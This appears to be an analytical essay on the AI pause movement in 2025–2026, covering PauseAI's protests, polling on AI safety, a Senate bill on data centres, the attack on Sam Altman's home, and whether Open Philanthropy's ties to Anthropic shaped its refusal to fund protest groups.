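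A donor who read the exchange concluded that Elmore had made a mistake rather than lied, and still thought well of PauseAI US. That seems reasonable, but people joined the protest under a false impression that two more sentences in the announcement would have prevented. The same donor argued elsewhere that minor inaccuracies are unlikely to make protests backfire, since many observational studies and about four natural experiments link peaceful protest to the results protesters want. But those studies concern votes and policies, and Samin was worried about losing the trust of experts, which could happen without affecting an election.

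### Has AI become a party issue?

A policy is *polarized* when people identify it with one party and the other party opposes it for that reason. AI safety had not become polarized among American voters by the autumn of 2026. *Trump and AI* (2026), a September survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 80% of Democrats, 73% of Republicans and 77% of independents put safety ahead of innovation in AI. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64% of adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. The concern was bipartisan, and few people thought either party was better at handling AI.

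The pollsters did not ask these people about a pause, so the results can't show whether support has grown since 2023. People can also say that safety matters without acting on it. The anonymous researcher distrusted polls for this reason and pointed out that 32% of Americans say animals should have the same rights as people, while far fewer are vegetarian.

Trump has made polarization more likely, though in the opposite direction from the one Elmore feared. Ortutay and Sanders reported that he has resisted calls to slow AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage. In the October poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. Republican voters have only partly followed him. In the September survey, 77% of them approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy. Another 42% were unsure, though, and might take his side if he held a firmer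 position.

The clearest test among politicians so far is a 2026 bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, both on the left, that would stop the construction of data centres and restrict chip exports. Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy and takes catastrophic risk seriously, attacked the bill in *Press Play To Continue*. He granted that it had some support across parties, since the Republican senator Josh Hawley had expressed sympathy with its concerns. But he thought an alliance of the populist left and right would put off the moderates whose votes any bill needs, and that condemning a pause could become an easy way for those moderates to show they weren't against technology.

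He also thought the politics would produce the wrong pause. People worried about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies greatly outnumber those worried about extinction, so they would decide what to keep when the bill's supporters had to compromise. Congress could pass a ban on building at home before an election, but a treaty would take years, so Congress would pass the ban and leave the treaty for later. AI development would then move to countries where American voters have no influence.

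Leicht rejected Elmore's argument about radical demands for the same reason. A climate activist can welcome almost any cut in emissions, but a partial pause could be worse than none. He also saw no moderates offering a milder version. Within hours, the Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman denounced the bill as "idiocy" and "China First". He preferred to start with transparency rules and whistleblower protections, then build up independent auditing, and only then decide which stricter measures were needed.

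His account of the bill is persuasive, but the point about moderates is out of date. By October, leading AI companies were themselves suggesting a coordinated slowdown, as Alexander (2026) described in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. That is a gentler version of what PauseAI wants, though the companies are not ideal moderates, because many people suspected them of advertising their products or trying to shut out competitors. Alexander thought these suspicions were clearly false and pointed out that experts outside the companies were just as worried.

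Associated Press reporters Ortutay and Sanders write that data centres also became a prominent issue in major races before the 2026 midterm elections. But voters who dislike data centres may not share the effective altruists' reasons. In a 2025 Seismic poll cited in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, existential risk ranked last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

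### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, somebody attacked the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with an incendiary weapon. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. He had no role in the organisation and had attended none of its events. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and all other violence.

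Critics argued that the group's message was dangerous even though its methods were peaceful. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows these groups, told Goldman (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026) that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious people even without a call to violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, thought that it would be wrong to blame the groups merely for existing and that ignoring people's concerns could itself lead to violence. PauseAI similarly argued that it gives frightened people something peaceful to do.

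Neither side can show what the suspect would have done if PauseAI had not existed. Transformer points out that decades of warnings about climate change have led to little violence against oil executives, which slightly favours the campaigners. Polls six months later also suggest that the attack didn't discredit worry about AI. But in 2023 Elmore had thought it increasingly unlikely that a few people's actions would taint the whole cause, and in April she was answering reporters' questions about the attack while preparing a peaceful demonstration on Capitol Hill.

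### Should safety researchers leave the companies?

Much of the inside game depends on people who work at AI companies to make them safer. In *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, published on 8 October, Bengio (2026) asked them to quit. He argued that safety work was not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. He quoted Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic the month before and described colleagues who accepted the race as inevitable and tried to do their own part safely. Bengio also had an interest in people leaving, because he was recruiting for his non-profit, LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design.

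Bengio acknowledged that there were "real reasons to continue", chiefly that employees have far more information and resources than the public. The anonymous researcher had argued at greater length in 2023 that the companies have the most advanced models, large amounts of computing power, experience of how people use AI, and confidential plans, and that most of these advantages would be hard to reproduce at a non-profit. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, did the opposite of what Bengio recommends. He explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was joining the company to help design the character of its AI model, Claude.

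Employees can also speak out without leaving. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that when Coxon resigned, key employees who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. If everyone with such views left, the company would lose its internal critics, and the public would lose people who can describe current conditions there. The case for leaving is stronger for those who, like the colleagues Coxon described, no longer expect to change anything.

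### What would have happened without the campaigners?

Protest groups did not create the public's support for a pause. YouGov found 58–61% support in the week after the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, before PauseAI existed. The groups have also stayed small. The "Stop the AI Race" protest in San Francisco in March 2026 drew somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer. Crowds of this size seem unlikely to have divided the country or made companies reorganise their safety research.

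The industry did more than campaigners did to bring AI into electoral politics. In August 2025 its supporters launched Leading the Future, a network of political funds with more than $100 million to help candidates who favour a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose those who don't. Elmore was right that AI would become political anyway. The anonymous researcher had claimed more narrowly that the risk of extinction in particular need not become controversial, and campaigners may have more influence over whether it does.

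Their influence is easiest to see in Sanders. He met Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at its offices in February 2026, and Leicht noticed him making arguments like theirs in the Senate. Sanders has spent his career opposing the power of billionaires, so he might well have opposed data centres without them, but he would probably have said less about extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares had only recently turned to public campaigning after years spent mainly on research.

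The calls for a slowdown in the autumn of 2026 owe more to events than to campaigning. Bengio, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed the United Nations Security Council after that year's incidents with AI agents, and Bengio wrote that the other two speeches were very similar to his. Years of campaigning may have made it easier for executives to call for a slowdown, but nobody has shown this.

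Deadlock does serious harm only if quiet work by insiders would otherwise have succeeded, and the record of that work is mixed. Insiders helped win President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the European Union's AI Act and a British institute that tests AI models. By late 2025, as Transformer reported, Trump had cancelled the order and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law.

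## Did the largest effective altruist funder refuse to back protest groups, and why?

Groups that work quietly with companies and governments have had far more money than groups that protest. Much of that money came through Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Holly Elmore says that in 2023 Open Philanthropy would not even explore the idea of a pause.

Open Philanthropy's staff investigate projects and recommend grants, which other funders usually pay for. The most frequent funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also sits on Open Philanthropy's board, according to Open Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz*. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that other donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion the organisation directed in 2025.

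A project can therefore go unfunded because the staff don't recommend it or because no donor wants it, and the applicant may never learn which. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance warned that most people who submitted an initial proposal would get no feedback.

### What the critics allege

Elmore made her complaint on the EA Forum in late 2025, while explaining why PauseAI US had not entered the Forum's annual vote on how to divide a donation fund. She wrote that Open Philanthropy had given her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause as a policy or a campaign goal. She said she now knew that it had done this to serve Anthropic's interests, and that its staff had lied to her. She did not say what the reasons were or whether she had formally applied for a grant.

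ControlAI, which lobbies British legislators, has a broader objection. Its *Designing the DIP* describes Open Philanthropy as expecting somebody to build superintelligence soon, and as placing allies in AI companies, governments and non-profits to try to make sure that "responsible" people do it. One example is a grant to OpenAI that came with a board seat for Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky. Another is the more than $80 million Open Philanthropy gave to CSET, a think tank whose fellows went on to work in President Biden's Commerce Department. ControlAI calls the plan undemocratic because nobody consults the public. That is a reasonable complaint about the OpenAI board seat, but it is weaker for CSET, since an elected government can ignore its advisers.

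Others complain about the balance between research and advocacy. The Center for AI Policy, where Thomas Larsen worked at the time of the 2023 debate, lobbied Congress to license frontier AI until it ran out of money in 2025. Its executive director estimated that AI governance groups had three times as many staff in research as in advocacy. A former employee repeated the figure in an account of the closure, but thought five to one was more realistic. The former employee also guessed that direct advocacy, such as lobbying, received about 2.5% of all AI safety money, or around $20 million a year, though this was very rough, partly because funders don't publish every grant.

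The centre is not a clear example of funders' prejudice, though. It hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lost two founding members after disagreements about its direction. People who knew the funders told the former employee that these failings explained most of its difficulty raising money. As far as the employee knew, every funder had at least looked briefly at the proposal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported the centre several times.

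### The ties to Anthropic

Several ties between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic are well documented. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, report that he once roomed with her brother Dario, the chief executive. Karnofsky joined the company in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which then contained the promise to pause. Moskovitz invested in an early Anthropic funding round.

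ControlAI also says that Karnofsky helped to found Anthropic. Mathews and Goldman describe close personal connections but no such role.

The most recent tie is Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic in November 2025, for which Elmore called him a sellout. Carlsmith acknowledged that a salary and shares could distort his judgement, and said he would try to stay financially able to leave. He also called some form of restraint on AI capabilities extremely important, but didn't think safety work should focus only on it. His move is weak evidence about grant decisions, because he had led a research team. Two other senior AI strategists, Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra, left the same year for research organisations.

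These ties gave people at the top of Open Philanthropy personal and financial reasons to want Anthropic to succeed, but they don't show that those reasons determined what its staff told Elmore. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also invested early in Anthropic, and the fund has given money to PauseAI US, so owning part of an AI company evidently doesn't stop a donor from funding protests against such companies.

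One EA Forum commenter suggested a subtler bias, in which Open Philanthropy's leaders are sincere, but organisations tend to hire people who already share their leaders' outlook, so nobody has to suppress a contrary view. This is more plausible than Elmore's account because it doesn't require anyone to lie, but it is very hard to test. A critic asked for evidence that Open Philanthropy was doing anything except helping Anthropic win. One of the grantees discussed in response was MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and someone who worked there replied that many of its participants go on to Anthropic.

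The conflict of interest could grow. All seven of Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* values these pledges at about $37.8 billion, based on the company's February 2026 valuation. That is nearly four times Moskovitz's estimated fortune. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, thought groups like PauseAI were unlikely to receive much of the money. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, expected Coefficient to be one of two main channels for donations from newly rich AI employees. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." But an organisation that hopes to advise Anthropic's staff on their giving has a reason not to annoy them.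 This might affect a future application from a protest group, though it can't explain much about a conversation in 2023.

### What the funder says

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, responded to critics of the funder on the EA Forum after the 2024 American election. He wrote about funding in general and did not discuss PauseAI. He said that Open Philanthropy declined most proposals for many reasons, and that a refusal did not show which one applied. According to him, the staff often thought a project was good but believed another donor would suit it better, or had other priorities that quarter. He said most of the guesses he had seen about particular refusals were wrong.

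That is a fair warning against reading a motive into a refusal, but it doesn't explain why Open Philanthropy wouldn't explore a pause. He came closer to explaining it when he said that the staff were very uncertain about the risks and what would reduce them, so they had mostly funded training and basic research rather than campaigns for specific measures, which would include a demanding one like a pause.

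Muehlhauser denied that his organisation was soft on AI companies. He thought the companies were creating enormous risks and taking inadequate precautions. He wrote that several grantees regularly criticised them and that some proposed rules nearly all the leading companies opposed.

In a separate post, he encouraged people who think superintelligence would kill everyone to say so "loudly and repeatedly". He considered the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. But he thought most concrete progress had come from dozens of people working for years, mostly out of sight. His examples included government AI safety institutes, chip export controls and AI companies' safety policies. He thought public argument might be necessary but was a small part of the work.

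These views are in some tension, because if political will is the main thing missing, one might expect a funder to pay people to build it. But a funder can want more public argument without believing that a particular group is good at it. One of his examples is also weaker now, because Anthropic has dropped the promise to pause from that safety policy.

### Whose preferences count?

In a comment on the 2024 post, a reader pointed out that Muehlhauser had said Open Philanthropy recommended right-of-centre policy projects to "several funders", without mentioning Good Ventures. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy. He wrote that the boundaries were fuzzy and might shift, and that the restriction was much narrower than some people claimed. He added that other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens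 of millions, available for such work, but that promising projects were scarce.

Another commenter disagreed, saying that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced and that the other donors turned down most of what it sent them. The commenter argued that people who might have worked with conservatives would therefore see little point in starting. Muehlhauser said the 95% figure was wrong, particularly for his own team. The two were partly measuring different things, since the commenter wanted to exclude grants that other donors would have made anyway.

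The exchange shows that the main donor's preferences can keep money from some kinds of campaign, for reasons unrelated to Anthropic. Nobody has shown that Good Ventures vetoed a grant to a protest group, but a veto is another possible explanation, and an outsider could not tell it apart from a decision by the staff.

### Why advocacy faces a higher bar

Funders also have a legitimate reason to be more careful with campaigns than with research. A failed research grant usually wastes only money, but a failed campaign can also make an issue partisan or help pass a bad law. The former Center for AI Policy employee noted that Congress rarely repeals laws in full.

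The former employee shared this concern but thought funders had set too high a standard, since a funder who thinks AI could transform the world within five years doesn't have time to wait for more research. Some funders also feared that a weak advocacy group would use up politicians' time. The former employee replied that meetings make politicians more interested, and mentioned a congressman who attended one of the centre's events and later went to others. But the centre's director had estimated that an average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, in which case one bad meeting could use up most of that time.

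Under US tax law, donations to organisations that mainly lobby are not deductible, and many foundations can't make them. This explains some of the caution about groups like the Center for AI Policy, though a group can organise protests without mainly lobbying.

### What the groups have received

PauseAI, the international organisation, said in June 2026 that it had operated on less than $600,000 since 2023, or roughly $200,000 a year. PauseAI US, which raises money separately, had a staff of three. Elmore projected a budget of $440,000 for it and hoped to raise $1 million in 2026. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a $200,000 grant, published that May. Elmore has named both that institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as donors, and she thinks having several funders makes her group healthier than charities that depend on Open Philanthropy. PauseAI US also came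 close to winning money in the Forum's 2024 donation vote, so many ordinary members of the community evidently liked it.

Open Philanthropy works on a much larger scale. In 2024 it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Technical AI safety alone received $157 million in 2025, more than three times as much as the year before. The funder's staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they expected Good Ventures to pay for about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026. At that rate, Good Ventures would spend the equivalent of PauseAI's three-year total in a little over five hours. A single grant to Redwood Research in November 2025, worth $36 million according to Smith, was sixty times that total.

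Open Philanthropy does fund some advocacy. Its published list of 25 grants from 2025 includes $2.32 million for Global Shield and $580,236 for Good Ancestors Policy, both for advocacy on global catastrophic risks. None of the 25 went to a protest group, but the list covers only some of that year's grants, so it doesn't rule one out.

Coefficient Giving's statements since then suggest more interest in policy, but not in protest. Its call for AI governance proposals, which closed in January 2026, named six subject areas, including policy development, law and international governance. Public campaigning was not one of them, though staff would consider exceptional projects outside the list. The call also suggested that projects needing less than $200,000 a year should ideally seek funding elsewhere, which would have put PauseAI near the limit. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*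 later listed advocacy in neglected countries as a gap Coefficient wanted to fill. Coefficient also appointed its first managing director of public policy, Caleb Watney.

Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it has too much influence over the field. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it asked new donors to enter, partly to correct its blind spots. The request is sensible, but protest groups still have to look to other donors for funding.

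### Is PauseAI good value?

PauseAI argues that it has achieved remarkable results for the money spent. It had national groups in more than fifteen countries, and about 200 people were applying to volunteer each month. In February 2026 it helped organise a London march of about 300 people, which it called the largest AI safety protest so far. It also held a conference at the European Parliament, which eight members of the parliament attended. One of them, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with the campaigners but asked for more public support, which PauseAI says it can provide.

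The best policy result PauseAI reports also came from that conference. It says the event led Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the parliament, to suggest adding restrictions on models that pass certain capability thresholds. This is only a suggestion, and it is closer to a conditional pause than to the halt PauseAI wants.

The low figure of $600,000 is partly misleading. It leaves out the work of many volunteers and of PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, who worked full-time without pay for two years. That work should count if those people could have done something else useful. Other organisations also helped to arrange the London march, so PauseAI can't take credit for the whole crowd.

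One commenter on PauseAI's June appeal thought it was impossible to judge the group without discussing PauseAI US, which the appeal had mentioned only to say that it was separate. PauseAI's staff replied that the appeal was already very long and promised to say more later. The commenter had a point, because the public is unlikely to distinguish two groups with almost the same name, and doubts about the American group's accuracy can easily spread to the other. Another commenter asked whether local organisers knew that the central office had enough money only until October.

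PauseAI said it needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to expand as planned. The larger sum is about 0.1% of what Good Ventures was expected to spend on AI in 2026, so cost would be a poor reason to refuse. Fournes was at least 80% confident that ten times the resources would let PauseAI build a large and effective movement in under two years. Donors have little evidence for checking that forecast, because PauseAI had no participation figures for its campaigns until it introduced an email tool in 2026.
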